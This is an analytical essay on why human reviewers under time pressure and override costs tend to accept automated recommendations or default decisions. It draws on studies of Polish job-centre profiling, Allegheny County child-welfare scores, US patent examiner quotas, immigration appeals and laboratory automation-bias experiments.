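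But Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied a child-welfare agency for two years and saw something quite different from Douglas County. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, caseworkers there relied heavily on algorithms to assess children's mental health needs, choose foster carers and set the carers' pay. The law required them to use the tools, which they often found impractical and frustrating, so heavy reliance on a tool doesn't have to come from trust in it.

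Virginia's pretrial officers fall between these cases. They can reject the software's recommendation if they explain why in writing, but state guidelines limit this to 15 percent of cases. One officer told Riley that nobody should override the tool, while another did it so often that the state questioned him. Others influenced the recommendation before it appeared. One described going back to the entries for employment and drug history when a defendant was close to a cutoff, to see whether a change would alter the recommendation. The definitions were loose enough to allow this, and two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether employment meant 20 hours of work a week or 30. If an officer changes an entry and then accepts the new recommendation, the file shows agreement with the software, although the officer has in effect made the decision.

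Lipsky's theory gives good reason to expect officials to approve by default when the recommendation comes first, time is short and accepting it closes the case. It doesn't imply that officials will always defer to software, particularly when they have already done the work themselves. Eiermann and colleagues leave open what would happen in understaffed agencies or where people must decide much faster. A useful experiment would show the Douglas County teams the score at the start of the discussion and give them one minute instead of twelve.

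## Why does disagreeing with the system cost more than agreeing?

A reviewer can often accept a recommendation with one click, while rejecting it takes more work. The software may open extra screens and ask for a typed reason, or a supervisor may have to approve the change. The system may also record the override under the reviewer's name, so a manager can see who made it if it later proves wrong. A reviewer who wrongly accepted a recommendation, however, can point out that the system made the same mistake. Some agencies also limit the number of overrides. In Virginia, each override by a pretrial officer counts toward a 15 percent guideline.

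Disagreeing with the system takes extra minutes, which are much harder to find under a tight quota. Getting a supervisor's consent takes two people's time, and the case stays open while the reviewer waits. Fear of blame depends less on the quota, because even a reviewer with plenty of time may not want their name on an override. A lower quota would give reviewers time to type a reason for disagreeing, but they might still approve the decision.

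A simple formula combines these costs. Suppose a reviewer has looked at a case and believes that the recommendation is wrong with probability p. Correcting a wrong recommendation is worth B minutes of effort to the reviewer. Overriding a correct one brings complaints and blame that are as bad as losing L minutes, and any override takes k minutes longer than an approval. The expected gain from overriding is p × B and the expected cost is k + (1 − p) × L, so overriding is worthwhile for the reviewer only if:

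p > (k + L) ÷ (B + L)

If B and L are both 10 minutes and an override takes no extra time, the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If an override requires a three-minute note, the reviewer overrides only when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 65 percent. If a mistaken override also brings three times as much blame, that threshold rises to about 83 percent.

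These figures are invented, and a reviewer who cares a lot about getting cases right has a higher B and a lower threshold.

### Why organisations ask for reasons

An official who rejects a recommendation without explanation may have spotted a mistake or just dislike the applicant. A written reason helps a supervisor tell the difference and gives the applicant something to contest. It can also show developers where the software goes wrong.

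Some evidence supports the worry about bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on American pretrial decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Overrides can also make predictions less accurate. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under US federal probation supervision. Officers scored each person on 15 risk factors, and the total placed the person in one of four risk levels. Officers then changed the level for 10.6 percent of people, nearly always upwards. Almost half of the low-risk people whose level they changed went to the highest level, although only 7 percent of the low-risk group had a new arrest within two years.

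Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and changed levels predicted new arrests. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Among the people whose level officers changed, the original levels scored 0.67 and the changed levels scored 0.56.

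The fall was much steeper where officers applied a policy on sex offences than where they used their own judgment. The policy let officers raise the risk level of people convicted of these offences regardless of their risk score, and officers put 93 percent of the people they moved under it in the highest level. That left almost nothing to distinguish these people from one another, and the accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. For discretionary overrides, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers most often cited substance abuse to justify these overrides, but the original assessment already covered it, so they may have counted it twice.

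Closer supervision could have prevented some arrests among the people whom officers moved to a higher level, which would make sound overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rate of new arrests was 15 percent under both sets of levels. But both sets describe the same people, so the overall rate would be the same under both whether or not supervision prevented arrests.

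The study gives stronger evidence that careless overrides do harm than that requiring written reasons prevents it. A supervisor had to approve every override, and discretionary ones also needed a comprehensive written justification, yet the predictions still got worse. They might have been even worse without these rules, but the study had no comparison group of officers exempt from them. In the formula above, making overrides harder leaves only the ones reviewers feel surest about, which can still be wrong.

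### Poland's three profiles

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes software that job centres in Poland used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The assessment had 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, such as a person's age, education and time out of work. A counsellor asked the rest in an interview and ticked the answers on a fixed list, which the ministry advised counsellors to conceal. Each answer had a score, and the software calculated the profile from the scores.

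The first profile was for people with the highest "employment potential". The second was for people with average potential and gave access to the widest range of services. The third, for people with the lowest potential, excluded about a third of the unemployed from the regular programmes, and the few alternatives hardly existed in practice. A counsellor who accepted someone's assignment to the third profile was therefore usually refusing them help, and the unemployed person had no right of appeal.

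Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type a justification, and the software recorded the change. It also showed a warning in green that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take this figure from a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to job centre directors, probably the one dated 4 September. Later research on the system puts the share below 4 percent. Since 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, many knew how to override the software and had been willing to do it, but they did so very rarely.

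Confidence in the software is unlikely to explain the reluctance to disagree with it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a chapter in a civil-society report, cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the written justification, which took time and could attract scrutiny from the central ministry rather than from a counsellor's own supervisor.

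Counsellors were short of time. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took no more than four minutes. A three-minute note would have lengthened the average interview by more than half.

Disagreeing could also create work long after the interview. Counsellors might meet people in the second profile as often as once a week, but those in the third as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor called the third profile "a big plus" because it meant not having to take care of those people. Moving someone from the third profile to the second could add many appointments to a counsellor's already full schedule. Since the person couldn't appeal, the counsellor was unlikely to have to deal with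 a wrong approval later.

The 0.58 percent probably understates how often counsellors disagreed, because they could influence the result before the software produced it. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, and one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a person whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. A different answer might have led to a different profile, and counsellors didn't have to give a written reason for the answer they chose. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such workarounds as a way for staff to avoid openly correcting the software. Virginia's pretrial officers did something similar when they went back over the entries for defendants close to a cutoff.

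Overriding the software sometimes made things worse for the unemployed person. Staff at one job centre described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile regardless of their score. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude seemed not to match their answers, so they could act on suspicion. Requiring them to explain such changes is meant to guard against unjustified ones.

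The override rate also doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release in 2016, so a counsellor who thought a profile looked odd had little way to find out why. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes some clerks for whom the computer made the final decision and others who treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how staff oversee the software.

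Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the profiles violated the constitution, and the government stopped using them the following year.

### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from the software far more often. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and another whether the hotline would receive another report. The displayed score was the highest that either model gave to any child involved in the call.

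If a child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. A worker could still close the call without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some database queries return zeros instead of the correct figures. The models used these wrong values, so workers had seen some scores that were too high or too low, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed ones. If workers had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have treated calls with the same displayed score alike, whether it was right or wrong.

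The study covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including the 19 months before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out calls without a score and those where workers had no choice, for example because the law required an investigation.

Workers sent 66 percent of all calls labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57 percent of the calls given that label by mistake. The 66 percent includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls must be somewhat larger than 9 percentage points.

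Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on for investigation almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. Their judgment appears to have been good, since after investigation the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

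However, only closing a labelled call required a supervisor's approval. A worker who thought a score was too low could send the call for investigation without approval. So only the figures for false alarms cover overrides that required an extra step, and they show the smaller difference. But the need for approval can't be the whole explanation, because workers also showed no clear tendency to correct inflated scores below the top range, where they mostly didn't need permission. They may have been reluctant to close a call that could involve real danger.

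A worker who ignored the score and read the records carefully would also have seemed to correct the faulty scores, but the tool did change what workers did. Among calls whose correct score qualified them for the label, the share that workers sent on rose from 58 to 71 percent, while the overall share stayed at about 45 percent.

| | Poland | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 234 people per counsellor in 2014; interviews averaged 5.2 minutes | Calls per worker not reported |
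| Information | Interview answers and job-centre records; scoring rules secret until 2016 | The call itself and hundreds of items in county records |
| Requirement for an override | A typed reason on a recorded change | A supervisor's approval, only for closing a labelled call |
| Effect of accepting | A third profile meant fewer appointments | An investigation took up limited capacity |
| Share overridden | 0.58 percent of all profiles | 34 percent of labelled calls |

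The percentages in the last row don't measure how diligent the two groups were, because the Polish figure covers every profile, while the Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk calls, where the label took no account of what the caller had just said. Still, needing a supervisor's approval doesn't always stop people from overriding the system.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason. When the software counted a family's past contact with the agency as zero, the worker could still look up the true history. The workers had time to do so and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Polish counsellors also had records and could question the person directly, but 20 seconds per question left them little time to check.

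The incentives differed too. The Allegheny agency seems to investigate as many calls as its resources allow, so investigating a false alarm could leave less capacity for another child. A Polish counsellor who accepted a third profile kept more time for other clients. We can't isolate the effect of time pressure by comparing two places that differ in so many ways, but all of these differences favoured overrides in Allegheny.

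### When refusing is the cheap option

Rejecting a recommendation is sometimes easier than accepting it. If accepting took 9.5 minutes longer than rejecting, k in the formula would be −9.5. With B and L still at 10 minutes, the threshold would be 2.5 percent. A reviewer of a system that errs in 5 percent of cases would then have reason to reject every recommendation without checking. When time is short, reviewers tend to default to the quicker action, so they tend to approve by default when accepting is quicker.

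Whether the default helps or harms the applicant depends on who has to write what. Imagine two benefit offices that receive identical applications and allow 60 seconds per decision. In the first, software supplies the wording of a refusal, so refusing takes 10 seconds, while an official who grants a benefit needs 240 seconds to write up the award. In the second, granting takes 10 seconds and refusing takes 240, because the official has to write the reasons for refusal. Leave aside the time needed to read the file. If x is the share of decisions that take the longer time, an office meets its quota only if:

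240x + 10 × (1 − x) ≤ 60

This limits x to about 22 percent. The first office can grant at most 22 of every 100 applications, and the second can refuse at most 22. If half the applicants qualify, the first office has to turn away at least 28 qualified applicants, and the second has to accept at least 28 unqualified ones. Each office would need 125 seconds per decision to get every case right.

Some review processes make it easier to deny a case, and others make it easier to approve one. The insurer Cigna gave its doctors prepared text for denials, while a patent examiner has to set out the grounds for a rejection. For a content moderator, one action may take only two more steps on the screen than another, but a moderator repeats the process hundreds of times a shift.

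Rewards can also change which option is more attractive to staff. Polish job centres could offer services meant for the second profile to people in the first, but only in exceptional cases. Centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One manager told staff to use the exception for motivated clients from the first profile, "because we will have higher employment efficiency". Using the exception improved the centre's results, whereas changing a client's profile required staff to write a justification that the ministry might examine.

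An organisation can therefore decide which mistake to make harder. Allegheny County required the extra step for closing a labelled call, presumably because it considered leaving a child in danger worse than making an unnecessary visit. An insurer that considered wrongful denials worse than wrongful approvals could require its medical directors to write out the reasons for every denial, even when the software recommended it. Requiring reasons for both approvals and overrides, as some experiments have done, would make the effort involved more equal, but writing them would take time that reviewers need for checking.

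## Do officials with less time per case approve more?

Some of the strongest evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which gives examiners less time per application with each promotion. Researchers can therefore compare the same person doing the same job with more time and with less. In the years they studied, examiners judged applications without an AI recommendation, so automation bias can't explain the results.

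### Why granting a patent takes less work than refusing one

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define the exclusive rights the applicant is seeking. American law presumes that the application qualifies, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it has to grant the patent.

To find a reason to reject an application, the examiner searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents and other publications. An invention isn't new if a single earlier document already covers it. The examiner can also reject it as obvious to a skilled person in the field, but that takes longer because the examiner usually has to piece together several documents and explain why someone would have combined them. Most first letters from examiners reject at least some of the claims, and the applicant can then amend them or argue back. A notice granting the patent needs essentially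 no justification.

Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*). The patent office enforces its time limits through a quota. Examiners earn up to two credits per application, and the office checks their totals every two weeks. In 2010, the office hired consultants to review the limits, and examiners consistently asked for more time. One junior examiner said they did not do what seemed right because "I'm essentially fighting for my life."

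The hours an examiner gets for an application depend on the technology and on the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10 to 15 percent, so an examiner at GS-14 gets about half as much time as one at GS-7 for the same application.

### The same examiners before and after promotion

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 and matched them with personnel records for about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors normally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner shouldn't receive better inventions than before. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in strictness between examiners.

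The table shows the hours allowed in two technologies and the rise in the grant rate, which is the share of decided applications that end in a patent. The overall grant rate was 68 percent.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
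| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, may sign first letters alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

Halving the time is therefore associated with a rise of 10 to 19 percentage points in the approval rate. Secondary accounts give different figures, partly because the 2014 working paper put the range at 9 to 19 points, while Frakes and Wasserman's *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), a submission to the Patent Office, mentions only the 19-point figure. The lower end is the safer estimate of the effect of time, since the upper end may include some of the effect of experience.

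If lost time explains the whole rise in grant rates, halving the hours per application changes the outcome for between one in ten and one in five applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

The changes in how examiners worked fit this explanation. After promotion, the share of their rejections based on obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. The overall average was 45 percent. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. That share fell by 5 points, but by only 2 after adjusting for experience. It's a crude measure of searching and covers only successful applications.

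### How good were the extra patents?

More grants could mean that examiners had been too strict when they had more time. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44 percent of the patents succeeded in both places, but those granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

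A 7-point drop in the average success rate can mean that the additional patents were much worse. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and 48 percent of those patents, about 29, also succeed in Europe and Japan. At GS-14, the same examiner grants those 60 and 15 more, and 41 percent of the 75, about 31, succeed abroad. So only about 2 of the 15 extra patents would have succeeded abroad. This is only a rough guide, because the starting figures are invented and the study measured the changes in grant rates and foreign success on different sets of applications.

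An American patent can be valid even if the same invention is refused a patent abroad, and Frakes and Wasserman call the comparison an imperfect benchmark. But if promotion had only made overly strict examiners less strict, the average patent they granted shouldn't have become less likely to pass a more expensive examination elsewhere.

### Could experience or looser supervision explain it?

Promoted examiners are also more experienced, and earlier research had found that experienced examiners grant more. But Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners who stayed at the same grade eventually granted less. Their grant rate jumped when they reached GS-14, then fell by more than 5 points by their ninth year at that grade. They may have been learning to reject applications more efficiently until the next promotion reduced their time per application.

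Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern either, because raises within a grade don't bring a steady rise in grants. The office also doesn't seem to favour lenient examiners for promotion, since those who were promoted fastest had lower underlying grant rates.

The evidence is weaker for junior grades. Only 16 percent of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so it is hard to separate the effect of a promotion from that of another year's experience. In the 2017 submission, Frakes and Wasserman call this "a very challenging statistical exercise." The results from GS-12 upwards are more reliable. Between GS-12 and GS-14, examiners' time per case falls by about a quarter, and the grant rate rises by 5 to 7 percentage points.

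Supervision is a more serious problem for the study. Examiners at the lower grades need a senior colleague to approve their decisions. Within GS-13, they can earn the right to sign first letters alone, and at GS-14 they sign everything themselves. Examiners at the higher grades might therefore grant more because fewer people check their work, rather than because they have less time.

But the grant rate also rises at promotions that leave the formal rules on supervision unchanged, such as the one from GS-11 to GS-12. Supervisors could still relax informally. Frakes and Wasserman consider this less likely because the main change was in obviousness rejections, which take the most time. That argument isn't decisive, because I'd expect an examiner who was slacking off to drop the most laborious task first too. Their better argument is that supervisors would have to relax as soon as an examiner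 was promoted and then gradually become stricter again to produce the pattern within each grade.

A change in 2010 avoids the problem, because the office gave all examiners two extra hours per application without promoting them. Frakes and Wasserman (2023), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied patents on approved drugs. Some cover the active ingredient, and secondary patents cover other features of the drug. After the change, secondary patents granted in the US became about 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in Europe as well, according to the study's online appendix. Patents on active ingredients showed no such improvement, perhaps because they were easier to judge. Comparisons before and after promotions gave a similar result, with a drop of 7 points for secondary patents and only 1 for active ingredients.

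The 2010 comparison covers only 520 secondary patents over four years and has no control group, so another change at the time could have contributed to the result. But the result agrees with the promotion study, and looser supervision can't explain it. Together, the two studies are good evidence that lack of time led examiners to grant patents they would otherwise have refused.

### Higher targets and AI search tools

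The Patent Office has since raised its targets. According to USPTO's slide presentation *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), examiners must meet 100 percent of their production target, up from 95 percent, to be rated "fully successful" in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. This change cuts the implied time per application by 5 percent. The office also raised the expected output of GS-15 examiners. For them, the two changes together cut the implied time by almost 12 percent.

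The office also tightened its checks. Supervisors must now do a streamlined review of every first letter from senior examiners before it goes out, and at least four in-depth reviews of each examiner's work per quarter, up from two. These reviews might catch some hasty grants, but in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that supervisors' quality reviews probably overstated how well examiners performed.

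Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expect quality to slip. But in April the USPTO (2026) said that it was improving quality and that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it had sent more first letters than it received new applications within a fiscal year.

The backlog of unexamined applications shrank from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026). But applicants' average wait for a final decision grew by 11 percent. The backlog counts only applications waiting for a first letter, so an application leaves it long before the examiner has finished. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests to continue examination after a rejection have risen sharply, partly because the office has worked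 through so many new applications.

GAO doubts that the patent office can reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. In fiscal year 2025, 7.6 percent left, up from 2.9 percent five years earlier. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that higher targets and less training could keep the rate high. A higher quota could therefore reduce the number of applications the office can examine, because fewer examiners would be left to do the work.

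The office has also expanded its AI search tools. In a pilot that began in October 2025, software searches the prior art before an examiner starts work, but it doesn't recommend granting or refusing the patent. According to Mondaq's *Will you help the USPTO test AI generated prior art searching*, examiners treat the documents the software finds like their own search results and need to list them only if they use them to reject a claim.

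A tool like this could make examiners less inclined to grant by default, because it saves time on the search that a rejection needs. Examiners still have to read the documents and write up the argument, and any benefit could disappear if the office cut the time allowed per application to match. The pilot has been too small to show whether the tool has this effect. By mid-April 2026, applicants had filed 169 petitions to join and the office had granted 76, against a target of at least 3,200 applications, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art pilot* (2026).

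Patent examiners may get more software. In October 2026, Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to a year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

The promotion study will be hard to repeat on these changes because USPTO raised targets, added reviews and expanded AI search at about the same time. The office may also have stopped assigning applications at random. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it planned to start automatically matching each application with the best-suited examiner in October 2020.

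### Social Security judges and their 500 decisions

Patent examiners save time by granting applications. In a dispute over American disability benefits, judges said that a quota pushed them toward granting claims too. People whose claims a state agency has refused can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration. In 2007, the Administration asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. At 500, a judge must decide about two every working day, which leaves roughly four hours for each, including holding the hearing, reading the medical records and writing the decision.

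The judges' union sued, arguing that the goal was really a quota and that it favoured awarding benefits, because a denial takes more writing. A claimant who has won everything also has no reason to appeal, so a judge can expect less trouble from an award.

In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of the suit. Judge Richard Posner treated the quota as a dispute about working conditions that didn't belong in that court, and he distinguished an attempt to influence judges' decisions from a workload rule that happened to affect them. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the quota had led to more awards.

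National figures give the judges' argument little support. Judges awarded benefits in about six out of ten cases around 2009 but in fewer than half by the mid-2010s, although the quota was still in place. The agency had meanwhile begun to scrutinise awards more closely, which may have outweighed the pressure to save time. The quota could still have made awards more common than they would have been without it, but the case includes no before-and-after comparison like the one of patent examiners.

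An award also overrides the state agency's earlier refusal. If the judges were right, their quota encouraged them to overturn that refusal, because upholding it meant more writing.

### Immigration appeals after 2002

The Board of Immigration Appeals made it quicker to uphold a judge's decision than to overturn it. The Board, part of the US Justice Department, hears appeals against immigration judges' decisions, such as deportation orders. In 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft introduced a reform to clear the Board's backlog of about 56,000 cases.

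Before the reform, panels of three members decided many of the appeals. Afterwards, a single member decided most of them and could affirm the judge's decision in a short standard order without an opinion. The Board had allowed this in some cases since 1999, but the reform made it routine. A member who wanted to reverse the judge usually still had to involve two colleagues.

The backlog fell to about 33,000 by October 2004. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), the federal appeals court in Boston mentioned a report that one member had decided more than 50 cases in a day, about one every ten minutes.

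The Board also began ruling for immigrants less often, from about one appeal in four to about one in ten, according to a 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association. Many people who lost took their cases to the federal courts, which received fewer than 2,000 of these cases in 2001 and more than 12,000 in 2005.

Posner, who later rejected the Social Security judges' challenge, was one of the Board's harshest critics. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), he wrote that his court had reversed the Board at least partly in 40 percent of 136 cases over the previous year, compared with 18 percent of other civil cases that the government had won and its opponent appealed. He blamed both immigration judges and the Board.

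Defenders of the reform pointed out that long delays harm people with good claims, and that a brief order doesn't prove a member failed to read the file. The court in *Albathani* accepted the procedure on similar grounds. Many appeals were presumably weak, and courts nationwide left most of the Board's decisions in place.

The fall from one in four to one in ten may not be the effect of haste alone, because the reform made other changes that would have reduced the number of successful appeals even if members had had unlimited time. Ashcroft cut the Board from 23 positions to 11, and critics found that the members who left had ruled for immigrants more often than those who stayed. The Board also lost most of its power to reconsider the facts, so it had to accept some findings that it could previously have rejected.

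From October 2018, the Justice Department required immigration judges to complete 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating, with higher courts sending back fewer than 15 percent of their decisions. That allows about three hours per case for a judge who works full time and takes no holidays. The judges' union objected that the quota threatened their independence. The department suspended it in October 2021. Despite the quota, the backlog in the immigration courts grew from about 800,000 cases to about 1.4 million over those three years, as new cases kept arriving and the pandemic closed courtrooms. With so much else changing, these totals are weak evidence of how the quota affected individual decisions.

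### What changes when software makes a recommendation

Patent examiners are trained specialists who spend hours on each application, but having less time still changed their decisions. A quota can therefore increase approvals even when reviewers have no automated recommendation to rely on. Examiners could grant a patent more quickly than they could refuse one. When reviewers do have an automated recommendation, the quicker decision is often to accept it, even if it is a refusal.

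The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. An examiner who loses a few hours can do a shorter search, but a content moderator with 19 seconds may have to skip the check altogether. However, accepting an accurate system's recommendations unchecked may do less harm than presuming applications valid, because the recommendations contain useful information, while the legal presumption is the same for every application.

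A small group of USPTO applications is closer to automated recommendations. In about 8,500 cases a year, another country's patent office has already found claims allowable, and the applicant asks for faster treatment on that basis. USPTO says American examiners allow these applications in their first letter about twice as often as other applications. The claims may be better because the foreign examiner has already made the applicant narrow them, or American examiners may be relying on the foreign result. In October 2025, USPTO cut the credit for such an application from 2 to 1.5, which leaves examiners a quarter less time to check for anything the foreign examiner missed.

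## Does time pressure make people follow AI advice in experiments?

In most laboratory experiments, people under time pressure rely more on AI advice, but it is less clear that they also accept more of its mistakes. Participants receive recommendations from software, which patent examiners did not. Researchers can decide when those recommendations are wrong and change only the time available.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 920 right. If people accept 80 percent of both its right and wrong answers, they end up with 752 correct answers. If time pressure raises acceptance to 90 percent, they end up with 836 correct answers but accept 72 of the system's 80 wrong answers instead of 64. A researcher who looks only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss that people accepted eight more wrong answers.

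### Puzzles with a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest rise in people accepting bad advice. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and a set of rules, which gave participants enough information to work out the best medicine. An AI suggested the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a usable but second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent.

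In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the second clock turned red and went into negative numbers, but nothing else happened. People scored 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best. The table gives the results first without the clocks, then with them.

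| | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Second-best or wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

The rise from 41 to 59 percent is statistically significant, but it is less alarming than it looks because about half of the suggestions counted were medicines that worked.

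The average score per puzzle hardly fell. At these speeds, a participant who saw the advice with the puzzle would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without the clocks and score about 12 points. With the clocks, the same participant would finish about 29 and score about 22. A manager would probably be pleased with the higher total, but the points lost to poor prescriptions would also rise, from about 4 to about 8.

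The other experiment had 159 participants, who worked in five-minute blocks with and without clocks. When advice was shown from the start, they accepted 51 percent of the poor suggestions without clocks and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who started without clocks sped up when the clocks appeared and stayed fast after they were removed, which would hide part of the clocks' effect. If reviewers behave the same way, relaxing a quota for a week may show little about its effect.

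### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Experts were more resistant. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred towards the end of it, but participants could still answer late.

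The study measured how far each person moved from their earlier estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first said 20 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 60 percent and then answered 40 percent had moved halfway, which counts as 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted the cases in which a person's first estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a certain DNA test, and the person then followed wrong AI advice to the other side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. They conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. With so few cases and such varied errors, the difference in severity could easily be chance.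 Nobody repeated the estimates without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may just be people judging the same image differently two weeks later.

The AI helped overall. Under the countdown, participants were off by an average of 15.3 points without the AI and 12.2 points with it. Participants who had neither the AI nor a countdown were off by 13.6 points.

A second paper on the same 28 people, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), examined confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. Participants gave the AI's figure more weight when it was close to their own mistaken estimate, so they were likely to keep a mistake they shared with the AI. The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it. One explanation they offer is that rushed people rely on the advice whether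 or not it matches their own view.

### Faces that disappear after two seconds

A more recent experiment had more participants but very few wrong recommendations. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. Neither answer had a time limit. Participants knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

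Participants' first answers were correct about 68 percent of the time after ten seconds of viewing and 63 percent after two. Seeing the system's verdict raised accuracy to 80 and 78 percent, which closed more than half of the gap. Participants would have scored higher if they had always agreed with the system.

Participants changed their answer on 14.8 percent of pairs after viewing them for ten seconds and 17.7 percent after two seconds, a relative increase of about 20 percent. Much of this increase can be explained without greater trust in the system. First answers were wrong about 15 percent more often with the shorter viewing time, so an accurate system contradicted people more often.

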